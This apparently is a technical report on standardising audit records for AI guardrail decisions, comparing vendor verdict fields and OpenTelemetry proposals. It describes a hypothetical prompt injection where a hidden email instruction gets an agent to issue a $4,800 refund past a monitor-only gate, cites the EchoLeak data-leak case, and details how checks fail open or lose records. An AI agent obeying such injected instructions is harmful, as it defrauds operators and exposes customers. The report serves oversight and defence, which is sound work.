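# Standard audit records for the decisions of AI safety checks

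## Safety checks, verdicts and the records they leave

A safety check in an AI product is an automated or human test that decides whether the system's input, output or action may go ahead. Vendors usually sell automated checks as "guardrails". Each check reaches one of four verdicts: allow, block, modify, or refer to a person. A decision record is a structured record of one verdict, including what the check examined, which rules it applied and what happened next.

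Many products record the decisions of their safety checks, but every vendor has its own format, and one AI application may contain checks from several vendors. Anyone investigating an accident or carrying out a routine audit then has to compare records in different formats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for autonomous agents, meaning that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Meeting this principle across products requires records whose fields mean the same thing in every product, and AI products do not yet have them.

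### Four kinds of check

An input filter examines text before the model reads it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers one in AgentCore, its platform for running AI agents. The example filter in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* scans a user's message for violent content and forbids the request if a classifier's confidence is above 0.7.

A tool-permission gate sits between an agent and its tools. An agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that acts by calling tools, for example to send an email, query a database or issue a refund. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule for a refund tool that lets only a user named John issue refunds, of $500 or less. The code printed below that description permits only amounts less than $500, so it would deny a refund of exactly $500. The discrepancy is trivial, but it shows why an investigator wants the exact rule in force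 rather than a description of it.

Output filters examine the model's answer before anyone receives it, and they may edit the answer instead of blocking it, for instance by deleting a card number. In a human approval, a person performs the check. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) describes a gate that can allow a call, deny it, or "require approval", in which case a human must agree before the call runs. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that a plain allow or deny is too coarse for agents and proposes six interventions: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back.

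### A refund of $4,800

In a hypothetical case, a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails. One email contains hidden instructions to refund the sender $4,800, an attack known as prompt injection. Vendor A's input filter scores the email 0.62 for suspected injection, below the threshold of 0.70, and allows it. The agent reads the email and calls the refund tool.

Vendor B's tool gate has a $500 limit and returns "deny". However, the shop is still testing the gate in monitor-only mode, in which the gate evaluates every call but blocks none, so the shop pays the $4,800. The agent then drafts a reply that quotes a card number. Vendor C's output filter removes the number, and the sender receives the reply without it.

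Logs often combine four things that this report separates. The score is the number or severity level that a check computes, and the verdict is the check's conclusion. The enforcement action is what the system then does, and the result is what happens in the world.

| Check | Score | Verdict | Enforcement action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A, input filter | 0.62, threshold 0.70 | allow | pass the email to the model | the agent reads the hidden instructions |
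| Vendor B, tool gate | none; a fixed limit | deny | none, because of monitor-only mode | the shop pays out $4,800 |
| Vendor C, output filter | none; a pattern match | change | delete the card number | the sender gets a reply without it |

A score is hard to interpret without its threshold, which can change over time. The same score of 0.62 would have blocked the email if the threshold had been 0.60. AWS recommends running a new filter in log-only mode for days or weeks and studying the scores from real traffic before settling on a threshold. In its worked example, the threshold changes from 0.70 to 0.65, but the policy keeps the same identifier. It also keeps the name "LogOnlyViolenceFilter" after it starts blocking traffic. A log that holds only the identifier therefore doesn't show which threshold applied on a given day.

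Verdict and enforcement can also diverge in ways other than monitor-only mode. AgentCore has a log-only switch on each policy and another on the whole engine that evaluates the policies, and the engine's switch takes precedence. An administrator could therefore list the policies, see the refund limit with the status ACTIVE, and not realise that the gateway lets every refund through. The system that Shaw studied records both the verdict and the enforced decision. In its observing mode, it logs a call that breaks the policy with `decision=DENY` and `effective_decision=ALLOW`, then lets the call run.

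A check may also return no verdict. When Shaw's gate cannot return one, the calling software either refuses the call ("fails closed") or lets it run and leaves a marker that it ran without a decision ("fails open"). The product fails open by default, even for agents whose policies it otherwise enforces.

An "allow" also doesn't establish that anything happened. Shaw sent 155,946 requests to the gate while deliberately crashing, freezing and cutting off the services it depends on. In 287 cases the gate recorded a decision but the caller got no answer, and a further 4,548 decisions arrived after the caller's two-second deadline. All of these are records of decisions and should not be counted as records of actions.

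### Traces and spans

OpenTelemetry, the open-source project behind the common tracing standard, defines a trace in *Traces* as the path of a request through an application. A trace consists of spans, each covering one unit of work. A span has a name, a start time, an end time, and identifiers for the trace, the span itself and its parent. Software uses these identifiers to rebuild the hierarchy of spans. Attributes are key-value pairs that carry details about the operation, such as the name of a tool.

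An event marks a single moment rather than a stretch of time. Programmers used to attach events to spans, but OpenTelemetry changed its advice in March 2026, and its *Deprecating Span Events API* recommends writing them as named log entries that link to the current span.

If the shop's software writes only standard fields, the refund looks roughly like this:

```
SPAN                              TIME (ms)        STATUS
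answer_email  (root span)             0 – 4,100    Unset
├─ input_filter                      10 –    60    Unset
├─ chat                              70 – 1,900    Unset
├─ tool_gate                      1,910 – 1,930    Unset
├─ execute_tool issue_refund      1,940 – 2,600    Unset
│     attribute: gen_ai.tool.name = issue_refund
│     event at 2,590: payment_accepted
├─ chat                           2,610 – 3,950    Unset
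└─ output_filter                  3,960 – 4,010    Unset
```

A span's status can be Unset, Error or Ok. Unset is the default and means that the operation finished without an error. Vendor B's gate worked as intended and returned "deny" after 20 milliseconds, so its status is Unset. Its line in the trace looks just like that of the filter that returned "allow", and an engineer who scans the trace for problems will miss the denial.

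The refund amount is missing too. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the list of agreed field names for calls to AI models and tools, makes a tool's arguments and result opt-in fields and warns that they may contain sensitive information. It also advises software not to capture prompts and model outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. That default is reasonable for a shop's customers, but it means that a trace with ordinary settings shows that the refund tool ran but not the amount or the email that set it off.

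### Debugging logs and audit records

Vendor B's gate probably logged a line such as `WARN refund denied (monitor)`. This is a debugging log entry. A programmer thought it might be useful and worded it for another programmer investigating a fault. Tallam contrasts such logs with audit records, which serve an auditor, a regulator or an incident responder, who may read them much later and may have access to only part of the system.

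Audit records in Tallam's sense all share a schema set by contract. They are complete by construction because the system produces one for each decision, whether or not a programmer thought to log it. A cryptographic seal makes later changes detectable. Tallam adds a harder requirement, that someone with only some of the records can still put an outer limit on what the system did.

The record would contain the decision, the policy clauses behind it, the whole chain of people and agents whose authority the action relied on, a report from each enforcement point on whether it carried out the decision, identifiers that link the record to related ones, and the seal. Vendor B's log line has a decision and a hint about the mode, but no policy clause, identifier or report on what happened to the refund.

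It also leaves out the person who chose monitor-only mode. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that approvals and waivers belong in the trail alongside the technical events. It gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers have to search experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads to find out which model version was live and who had approved it. The shop would face the same search to find out who left the gate in monitor-only mode, and until when.

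Protecting audit records against change is separate from ensuring that none are missing, and much easier. A common technique is the hash chain, in which each record contains a fingerprint of the one before, so later edits can be detected. The chain does not reveal the loss of the newest records, because no remaining record contains their fingerprints. Shaw demonstrated this by setting the gate's database to confirm writes before they reached the disk, and then crashing it. Over five runs, seven decisions that callers had already received disappeared from the record, and every chain still passed verification.

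### What an investigator would ask

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what an investigator of an agent incident needs. The list includes the inputs and outputs of every component, including classifiers and guardrails, and the exact version of the model and the system. One of their cases, EchoLeak, resembles the shop's. It was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that meant an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. They could conclude from public information that the software around the model had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but they could not determine why. They also could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway.

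The shop's investigator is better placed, with access to the trace and to all three vendors' logs, and would want to know at least this:

- Did any check return a verdict against the refund?
- Which policy version produced that verdict?
- Did the system act on it?
- Is anything missing?

The investigator can't tell from the trace alone whether a check returned "deny", but can find out from Vendor B's log if Vendor B stores monitor-mode results and the investigator knows to look for them. The policy version is usually harder to find because, as in AWS's example, a rule can change while its name or identifier stays the same. To learn whether the system acted on the "deny", the investigator has to match the gate's log entry to the refund tool's span. This is simple if the two records share an identifier. Otherwise the investigator has to compare timestamps, which may not be enough to identify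 the right refund on a day with hundreds of them.

Better fields do not solve the problem of missing records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that no field reveals an event that nobody wrote down. The remedy is to compare the log, in both directions, with a record that the agent does not write and that every relevant action must reach, which here would be the payment company's ledger.

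Zhao and colleagues also ask that anyone who makes a claim about an agent first specify the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed to settle it and who writes them, and a rule for deciding. An auditor can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. Supporting a claim takes more evidence than contradicting it. Suppose the shop claims that in March its gate stopped every refund above $500. One authenticated record of a $4,800 refund being paid contradicts the claim, even if half the other records are missing. To support it, the auditor would need evidence that the records cover every refund in the month, and one lost hour of logs could leave the claim undecidable.

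How much a structured record helps depends partly on which questions one picks. *Brain API* (2026), which presents a control system for agents, compares its own decision records with an ordinary gate's log on six questions that an auditor might later try to answer from the record alone. An auditor could answer all six from the decision records but only two from the ordinary log. The comparison slightly favours the decision records, since two of the six questions concern alternatives that an ordinary gate never receives and so could not report. Another question is whether the decision can be reproduced from the record. This matters to the shop because, with the 0.62, the threshold and the rule in a single record, anyone could check that "allow" was what Vendor A's filter should have returned.

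The common tracing standards have names for steps but not for verdicts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists eight operations, including `chat`, `execute_tool` and `invoke_agent`, none of which is a safety check. (That list comes from OpenTelemetry's main site; the project has since moved its AI conventions to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*.) Arize's *OpenInference Span Kinds*, which describes the conventions that the monitoring company uses, includes a kind called GUARDRAIL, so software can at least recognise that a check ran. But in the example in OpenInference's *span kinds*, the verdict is a sentence in the free-text output field that begins with "[BLOCKED]", and the confidence, 0.95, is inside a string of miscellaneous metadata. Another product could write "denied" or "true" in the same output field. The investigator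 can therefore find the span where each check ran, but still has to read three vendors' documentation to learn what the checks decided.

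## How AI vendors record a blocked request today

Suppose a customer emails the shop and threatens to hurt its staff. The shop runs the email through several vendors' safety checks before its agent reads it, and every check catches the threat. The shop now has several records of the same event, and they have very little in common.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filter for prompts and model outputs, returns a field called `action`. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* lists two values for it, `NONE` and `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`. Masking, in which the guardrail replaces a name or card number with a tag and lets the rest through, has no separate value, so a reader has to look for it in the entries for the individual filters. The entry for a content filter, such as the one for violence, has its own `action`, which AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists as `BLOCKED` or `NONE`. Another AWS format, defined in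 *GuardrailTrace*, uses `INTERVENED` instead of `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` as the top-level value, so an investigator has to search AWS records for both spellings.

For the threatening email, Google's Model Armor would return a `filterMatchState` of `MATCH_FOUND`, which Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* defines as the input failing one or more filters. OpenAI's moderation service would return `flagged: true`, and OpenAI's *Moderation* advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic decision to block. Both fields describe the email, whereas `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` describes an action the guardrail took. Recording all three as "blocked" would be wrong for any developer whose own code let a flagged email through.

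Microsoft produces both kinds of record. Its standalone service, Azure AI Content Safety, returns a category and a severity number but no verdict, as the sample response in Microsoft's quickstart guide shows. The guardrails in Microsoft Foundry, its platform for hosting models, add a `filtered` field that is true or false, according to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*.

Docker and Cisco designed their formats for audit. Docker's AI Governance records cover what an agent tries to do from inside a sandbox, such as opening a network connection or calling a tool. Docker would therefore record a verdict on an action the agent attempted because of the email, but not on the email's text. Cisco's DefenseClaw is a gateway that checks prompts, model outputs and tool calls.

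| Product | Verdict field and permitted values | Score | Policy identifier and version | Passes recorded? | Content in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails | `action`: NONE, GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED | confidence, NONE to HIGH | guardrail ID and version | yes; filter details on request | matched words and personal data |
| Azure, in Foundry | `filtered`: true, false | severity, safe to high | none in Microsoft's sample | yes | no prompt text |
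| OpenAI moderation | `flagged`: true, false | confidence, 0 to 1 | model name only | yes | none |
| Model Armor | `filterMatchState`: MATCH_FOUND, NO_MATCH_FOUND | confidence level per filter | filter version and dates | yes | prompt and response, if the customer turns logging on |
| Docker (actions only) | `decision`: allow, deny, and three values for approvals | none | policy and rule IDs, no version | yes | none; metadata only |
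| DefenseClaw | `action`: allow, warn, block | severity, INFO to CRITICAL | policy ID, fingerprint and counter, all optional | yes | redacted details |

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to chatbots, writes results into traces and gives its guardrail events their own namespace to avoid confusion with OpenTelemetry's conventions. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.tracing.constants* describes the guardrail fields only as "NeMo Guardrails-specific attributes for spans" and does not list permitted verdicts. The trace leaves out prompts and outputs unless the operator turns on content capture.

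A NeMo user has filed a feature request asking NVIDIA for an optional export that would turn each guardrail decision into a portable record, which an outsider could verify without access to the original system. The user gives the example of a lending bot that refuses a loan. The company could show a regulator its traces, but it could not easily prove which policy the bot had applied or that nobody had edited the record since. The proposed record would contain the decision, the names of the check and the policy, a reason, a confidence score, the context and the action that followed. It would not include the policy version or a threshold for interpreting the confidence score.

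### Keeping the content

The last column of the table involves a trade-off. If the shop turns on Model Armor's logging, the log contains the prompt, the response and the evaluation results, according to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*. An auditor could then send the same email through the filter again, but the log also becomes a store of customers' messages. Docker's records leave out prompts, outputs and parameter values but include the user's email address. Bedrock is somewhere in between. Its entries for personal data have a `match` field, so a shop that saves every response from a filter for card numbers may end up with a list of card numbers.

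Google also lets the customer attach a correlation ID to each request, and Cisco's records have fields for trace and span identifiers. Either would save an investigator from matching records by timestamp, if the shop passes the same identifier to every vendor.

### Policy versions

OpenAI's sample response identifies the classifier as `omni-moderation-latest`, an alias rather than a fixed version. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies that rely on its scores may need recalibration. A dated name appears in the title of OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). A shop that logs only the alias may not be able to tell a year later which classifier scored the email.

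An investigator needs to know both the version of the vendor's filter and the shop's own settings to reproduce a verdict. Model Armor's response includes the filter's version, its release date and the date Google expects to retire it, but not the confidence levels the shop chose in its template. Bedrock's response identifies the shop's configuration by guardrail ID and version, but has no field for the version of AWS's underlying classifier.

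A newer Bedrock interface has no guardrail version for the customer to record. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced the interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks, on June 16. It returns scores and leaves the decision to the customer's code, so the threshold and the verdict exist only in that code and in any log the customer writes. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* presents the absence of guardrail IDs and versions to track as an advantage, and it probably is one for a programmer whose agent takes dozens of steps per request and needs different checks at different steps.

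DefenseClaw has the most thorough fields for this purpose. A record can contain a SHA-256 fingerprint of the policy in force and a counter that goes up each time someone saves the policy. If an administrator changes a policy, a separate event records who did it, the old and new settings, and any reason given. An event like that could show the shop's investigator who had put the refund gate in monitor-only mode. However, the fingerprint, the counter and even the policy ID are optional. Cisco's audit schema requires only an ID, a time, an action, an actor and a schema version.

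### Filters that did not run

A pass is evidence of safety only if the check ran. Google defines `NO_MATCH_FOUND` as meaning that the input passed all filters. But another field, `invocationResult`, can be `PARTIAL` at the same time, which means that some filters failed or never ran. A common record that includes `NO_MATCH_FOUND` but omits `invocationResult` would therefore show an incomplete check as a full pass.

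OpenAI's scores have a similar problem. The harassment category does not support images, and according to OpenAI's documentation, its score is 0 when the input is only an image. But in the sample response, for a frame from a war film, the score is 0.0012. Either score looks as if the model checked the image and found no harassment. An empty list in a separate field, `category_applied_input_types`, shows that it did not check.

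Bedrock reports how many characters it examined out of the total. It lists filters that found nothing only if the caller asks for the full output, and even then it leaves out word lists and custom patterns. Docker records the reasons for refusals more precisely, with separate codes for a deny rule that matched, the lack of any rule allowing the request, an expired policy and an evaluation that failed. An investigator can therefore distinguish a deliberate refusal from a breakdown that stopped the agent.

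Software that sits between products can lose results too. Kong sells a gateway with a plugin that passes prompts to Model Armor. Before version 3.14, the plugin silently ignored any filter type it did not recognise, according to Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*. It now blocks the request.

### Severity, probability and a yes-or-no flag

Azure AI Content Safety rates text from 0 to 7 by the severity of the consequences of showing it, according to Microsoft's *Harm categories*. Bedrock's levels, from NONE to HIGH, instead measure the likelihood that the content belongs to a given category, as AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* explains. OpenAI's scores, from 0 to 1, also measure confidence.

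Severity and confidence can easily differ. Microsoft's example of violence at level 3 is "Some people just need to be slapped." A classifier could be almost certain that this sentence is about violence and still rate it as fairly mild. A garbled message that might be a bomb threat would get a low probability and a high severity. A shop could reasonably block the possible threat and allow the sentence about slapping, or send both to a person.

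Any-guardrail, a library from Mozilla.ai, puts such products behind a single interface. It divides Azure's severity by 7 and calls the result `score`, according to its page *Azure Content Safety*. By default, content fails at a severity of 2, which is a score of 0.29. The library's wrapper for OpenAI returns probabilities, according to *OpenAI Moderation*. In OpenAI's sample, the frame from the war film scores 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model does not flag it in that category. Content can therefore fail at 0.29 with Azure and pass at 0.38 with OpenAI, even when both products are working correctly.

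Any-guardrail takes the highest of Azure's four harm category scores by default, but it can average them instead. If the threatening email scores 7 for violence and 0 for hate, sexual content and self-harm, the average is 1.75. That is below the threshold of 2, so the email passes. The library keeps the raw severities alongside the converted score. An investigator could spot the problem from the raw severities but not from a log that contains only "allow".

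Researchers who compare products have to make similar conversions. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, puts four commercial products on one scale from 0 to 1. It converts an Azure severity of 2 to 0.286, the second of Model Armor's four levels to 0.33, and the "less likely" level of Lakera, another vendor, to 0.25. The even spacing is a convention, since a product's levels are ranked but have no set distance between them. That may be good enough for a benchmark, but an auditor should not treat the converted number as the output of the vendor's check.

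Reducing every result to "allow" or "block" loses more information, because it also removes how far the score was from the threshold. The injected email that scored 0.62 against a threshold of 0.70 would leave the same record as a harmless email that scored 0.01.

*MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for testing model safety, illustrates how much the conversion can matter. It compared two automated judges of whether a model had given a harmful answer. One, based on GPT-5.2, could rate an answer as partial compliance, while the other, an open classifier called WildGuard, could only answer yes or no. Using the same judgments on 290 turns from multi-turn attacks, the two agreed 62.1% of the time if partial compliance counted as safe and 77.9% if it counted as harmful.

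A common record should therefore keep the original score, say what it measures, and give the threshold. Bedrock's contextual grounding filter, which tests whether the source material supports an answer, already comes close because it returns both a numerical `score` and a `threshold`. For violence, Bedrock returns a `confidence` and a `filterStrength` instead. A higher strength blocks content at a lower confidence, so a filter set to HIGH blocks content even when the confidence is LOW.

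### Monitor-only modes

Several of these products have a monitor-only mode like the one on the shop's refund gate. AWS introduced Bedrock's version, called detect mode, in April 2025, in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025). Microsoft calls its version annotate mode, and Docker's is audit mode. When a check in such a mode finds a breach, the important fields look like this:

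```
Bedrock       "detected": true, "action": "NONE"
Azure         "detected": true, "filtered": false
Docker        "decision": "AUDIT_DECISION_DENY", "enforcement_mode": "audit"
Model Armor   "filterMatchState": "MATCH_FOUND"
```

The Bedrock values come from the example in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, where `action` holds the enforcement action and `detected` holds the conclusion. Docker's main field, `decision`, holds the verdict, and a reader has to check `enforcement_mode` to learn whether the verdict had any effect. Azure's pair of fields is probably the hardest to misread. Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API* describes an inspect-only mode in which Model Armor takes no action on the request. That mode is set in the customer's template and the result object has no field for it, so `MATCH_FOUND` looks the same whether or not Model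 Armor blocked the email.

Because of these differences, someone who counts every Docker "deny" as a blocked action will overstate how much the policy stopped, and someone who searches Bedrock's records for `BLOCKED` will miss everything that detect mode found. Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* describes a security alert that looks for repeated `BLOCKED` actions with high confidence, so the alert would not fire during a sustained attack on a company still running its guardrail in detect mode.

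A sample record in Docker's documentation leaves it unclear whether the request was blocked. The documentation introduces it as a request that a deny rule blocked, and the record has the decision `AUDIT_DECISION_DENY`. But its `enforcement_mode` is `audit`, which Docker defines as recording the decision without enforcing the policy. By that definition, the connection went ahead. However, the rule in the sample is a local one, and Docker defines `enforce` in terms of the organization's policy, so Docker may have enforced the local rule and only monitored the organization's. A field for what happened to the request would remove the ambiguity. Docker does have a separate category of record for the outcomes of actions that ran.

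When a network request needs a person's approval, Docker blocks it and writes a record. If the person approves, Docker writes a second record with the same approval ID but does not retry the original request, so "approved" means that later requests may go through. If the person dismisses the question, Docker writes no second record.

### When the checks themselves disagree

Even with perfect records, the shop might find that one vendor blocked the email and another allowed it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested language models from several companies as safety judges on the same items. The models were general-purpose, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, rather than packaged guardrail products. Pairs of models agreed on 63% to 88% of the items.

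High agreement can also be misleading if most items are harmless. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) had two judges label the same 400 model responses, and they agreed on 361, or about 90%. But Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, called 62 responses unsafe, and the other judge, based on a DeepSeek model, passed 26 of those. The DeepSeek judge called another 13 responses unsafe that Llama Guard had passed. An investigator cares mostly about the 75 responses that at least one judge called unsafe, and the judges agreed on only 36 of those.

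Some comparisons do involve commercial vendors. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they both over- and under-moderated hate speech aimed at particular groups. In online advertising, companies sell ratings of whether a web page is a safe place for a brand to appear. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compared three such vendors' ratings of the same news articles. Oracle and IAS disagreed on 30% of the 329 articles that only those two had rated, and IAS and DV disagreed on 37% of 94. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.42 for the first pair and 0.19 for the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.8.

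The advertising study suggests that the vendors disagree only partly because some are stricter than others. IAS rated articles unsafe most often and Oracle least often, yet Oracle rated 21 articles unsafe that IAS had rated safe. If the vendors differed only in strictness, a common record with scores and thresholds would explain most of their disagreement, but strictness alone would not produce those 21 cases.

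Giving every check the same written policy does not fix this either. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had Llama 4 and Llama Guard, two models from the same family, apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often failed to label targeted insults and profanity as rude, although the policy explicitly defines that category. A common format could make such disagreements easy to find by recording that both models applied the same version of the policy and reached different verdicts, but someone would still have to decide which model was right.

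A check's verdict can also depend on how the operator presents the policy. In the comparison of safety judges, adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review-committee notes to the policy text changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. An operator that records policy versions for audits should therefore keep the version number out of the text that the model reads.

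## OpenTelemetry's attempts to add a verdict to AI traces

The shop's investigator could avoid much of this translation if every vendor wrote its verdict into the same field of one trace. OpenTelemetry is the natural place to define that field, and several people have proposed one, but as of early December 2026 the project has no stable field for verdicts.

OpenTelemetry began in 2019. It became a "graduated" project of its host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, in May 2026, according to an engineer's blog post, *OpenTelemetry Collector*. It consists of programming interfaces, development kits, a protocol, semantic conventions, instrumentation and tools such as the Collector (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Instrumentation is the code that observes an application and writes the spans. The Collector receives those spans, can filter or change them, and forwards them to storage.

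OpenTelemetry's protocol moves data between systems, and its semantic conventions give the data a shared meaning. The conventions make an HTTP request look the same in a trace whichever library or programming language produced it. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that without them, two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a call to a model means.

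OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* says the generative-AI conventions cover the model an application called, the number of input and output tokens and, if the operator opts in, the full text of prompts, answers and tool calls. According to Wang, by August 2026 they also covered planning, memory, retrieval and MCP, a protocol for connecting models to tools.

A standard field needs more than an agreed name, because vendors may count different things. The field `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` should include tokens that the provider had already stored in a cache. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) explains that OpenAI's count includes these tokens and Anthropic's does not. If a programmer copies both numbers into the field without converting them, a heavily cached Anthropic call will look almost free. A verdict field would have the same problem, so it would need a precise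 definition and code to convert each vendor's result.

### The evaluation event

The conventions already have an event for the result of a test, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`. It arrived in version 1.38, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of the AI fields, defines four for evaluations: a name, a numerical score, a label and a free-text explanation. If the shop's first two vendors used the event for the refund, they might write this:

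```
                                VENDOR A             VENDOR B
gen_ai.evaluation.name          prompt_injection     refund_limit
gen_ai.evaluation.score.value   0.62                 (none)
gen_ai.evaluation.score.label   pass                 fail
gen_ai.evaluation.explanation   "below threshold"    "amount over $500"
```

Vendor B's event would look the same whether the gate had stopped the refund or, as happened here, let it through in monitor-only mode, because the event records the verdict ("fail") but has no field for the enforcement action. The event also has no field for the threshold or the policy version, so Vendor A's 0.62 is as hard to interpret here as in Vendor A's own log.

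The labels are also not standard. OpenTelemetry's examples include "relevant", "not_relevant", "correct", "incorrect", "pass" and "fail", and the possible values depend on the evaluator. The label exists because a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. This design suits the event's original purpose of grading the quality of a model's answers, but a program that counts refusals across three vendors would need a list of every label each vendor uses for a refusal.

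### Three proposals for recording a decision

GitHub user slovingu8688-beep asked OpenTelemetry in issue 3244, *Proposal*, for an event to mark the "judgment boundary". The user argues that the conventions record what a system did but have no standard way to show that it considered an action and deliberately did not take it. Investigators and auditors often need to prove this, and the issue cites the EU AI Act's traceability requirements as an example. The event would attach to existing spans and would not control anything.

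In the shop's trace, a refund that the gate had actually blocked would leave a `tool_gate` span and no `execute_tool` span. An investigator would have to infer the refusal from the missing span, but a fault could also explain its absence. An explicit record of the refusal would be better evidence. It still wouldn't prove that the customer got no money, since the agent might have tried again with ten smaller refunds. To rule that out, the investigator would have to check the payment company's ledger. Issue 3244 had no assignee and no linked code, and OpenTelemetry had labelled it "needs triage" and "experts needed".

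OpenTelemetry's pull request 3336 (a proposed edit to the project's files that other contributors review) suggested a smaller change, an outcome field. A maintainer reasonably asked how the outcome would differ from the existing score label, which can already be "pass" or "fail". An outcome field would be worth adding if it had a short, fixed list of values, so that software could count failures without knowing each evaluator's vocabulary. It still wouldn't record whether the verdict was enforced, so Vendor B's gate would report a failure for a refund that went through.

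Draft pull request 3233 goes further and gives a safety check its own kind of span, `apply_guardrail`. The span has a decision type, which can be allow, deny, modify, warn or audit. Separate finding events record what the check detected. This separation is useful because one check can detect several things but return a single decision. For example, Vendor C's filter might find a card number and a home address in the same reply, and its span would have two findings and one "modify" decision.

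The value "audit" is harder to interpret, but it presumably means that the system only records the problem. If Vendor B's gate wrote "audit" for the refund, the investigator would know that the gate had not intervened, but not whether it would have denied the refund or only warned about it. If the gate wrote "deny", the investigator might conclude that the shop had stopped the payment. One field can't hold both the verdict and the enforcement action when they differ.

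Contributors also disagreed about names and values, including whether to use "guardian" or "guardrail". Code that Microsoft has published uses both words. It has a class called `ApplyGuardrailScope`, and a separate class, `GuardrailDetails`, has a field called `guardian_name`. The choice matters little to an investigator as long as everyone uses the same word.

The dispute over whether to describe the service or the policy matters more. A record needs to name both the service, such as Azure AI Content Safety, and the policy, such as the shop's $500 limit, so that the investigator can tell whose software ran the check and which rule it applied.

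Contributors also disagreed over whether the verdict should have two values or three. Two values are easier to count, but neither "pass" nor "fail" describes a reply sent with a card number removed, or a check that timed out.

### The threat-detection proposal

On May 16, 2026, another GitHub user, eeee2345, opened pull request 5098 as an OpenTelemetry Enhancement Proposal (OTEP), the project's format for larger changes. *Agent threat detection semantic conventions* starts from the shop's problem. Vendors invent their own fields, such as `guardrail.rule` and `security.flag`, so an operator with several products can't count a week's high-severity blocks on tool calls.

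The proposal has five fields: the rule that matched, the ruleset and its version, a severity, an action, and an optional identifier for linking the detection to other records. The action can be "allow", "block", "warn" or "ask", where "ask" means a person has to approve. The action field is required whenever a check has run, so both passes and blocks are recorded.

The proposal deals directly with monitor-only checks. A check that reports "block" without blocking anything would mislead operators, so the action should be the decision that the system really applied. For the refund, Vendor B's gate would therefore write something like this:

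```
agent.threat.detection.rule_id    refund-limit-500
agent.threat.detection.ruleset    vendor-b@2026.04
agent.threat.detection.severity   high
agent.threat.detection.action     allow
```

This record shows that the gate did not stop the payment, but the gate's own verdict, "deny", is lost. The investigator could guess it from the matching rule and the high severity, but the same four values would appear if the rule's owner had deliberately set it to permit and flag large refunds. The product that Shaw studied avoids this ambiguity by recording the verdict and the enforced decision separately.

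Putting a version in the ruleset field makes it much harder to lose track of which rules were in force. But the version covers the vendor's rules, not the customer's settings, so `vendor-b@2026.04` could stay the same even if the shop raised its limit from $500 to $5,000.

The proposal has no verdict value for an output that a check has changed. It discusses adding "redacted" and "rewritten", but also the risk that vendors would use a longer list in different ways. It leaves the detail to each rule's documentation, so an investigator would have to go back to the vendors' manuals.

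None of the three designs records all the shop's checks properly:

| Check on the refund | Evaluation event | `apply_guardrail` draft (3233) | Threat-detection proposal (5098) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A scores the email 0.62 and allows it | label "pass", score 0.62 | allow, perhaps with a finding | allow; no score |
| Vendor B denies the refund in monitor-only mode | label "fail" | deny or audit | allow, with a rule and a severity |
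| Vendor C deletes the card number | any label the vendor chooses | modify | no matching value |

The threat-detection proposal is better suited to a fourth kind of check, human approval, because it has the value "ask". The `apply_guardrail` draft has no value for referring a decision to a person. A developer could combine the lists of values, but each list was meant to be short.

Reviewers had already changed the proposal's prefix from `gen_ai.` to `agent.` because some checks don't involve a model. Vendor B's gate, for example, compares an amount with a fixed limit. The change may not have been final, since eeee2345 describes the fields with the old prefix in a closing comment. There, eeee2345 also replaces the linking identifier with a "matched pattern".

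An automated review by GitHub's Copilot found an inconsistency in how the proposal describes the linking identifier. The text calls it unsuitable for matching large numbers of records inside a tracing system, but later calls it the natural way to match a detection with its repair. Another participant, luckyPipewrench, wanted the proposal to stop naming particular products so that no single ruleset would appear favored. The proposal's example used rule IDs from Agent Threat Rules, an open ruleset that the proposal also listed as a prototype.

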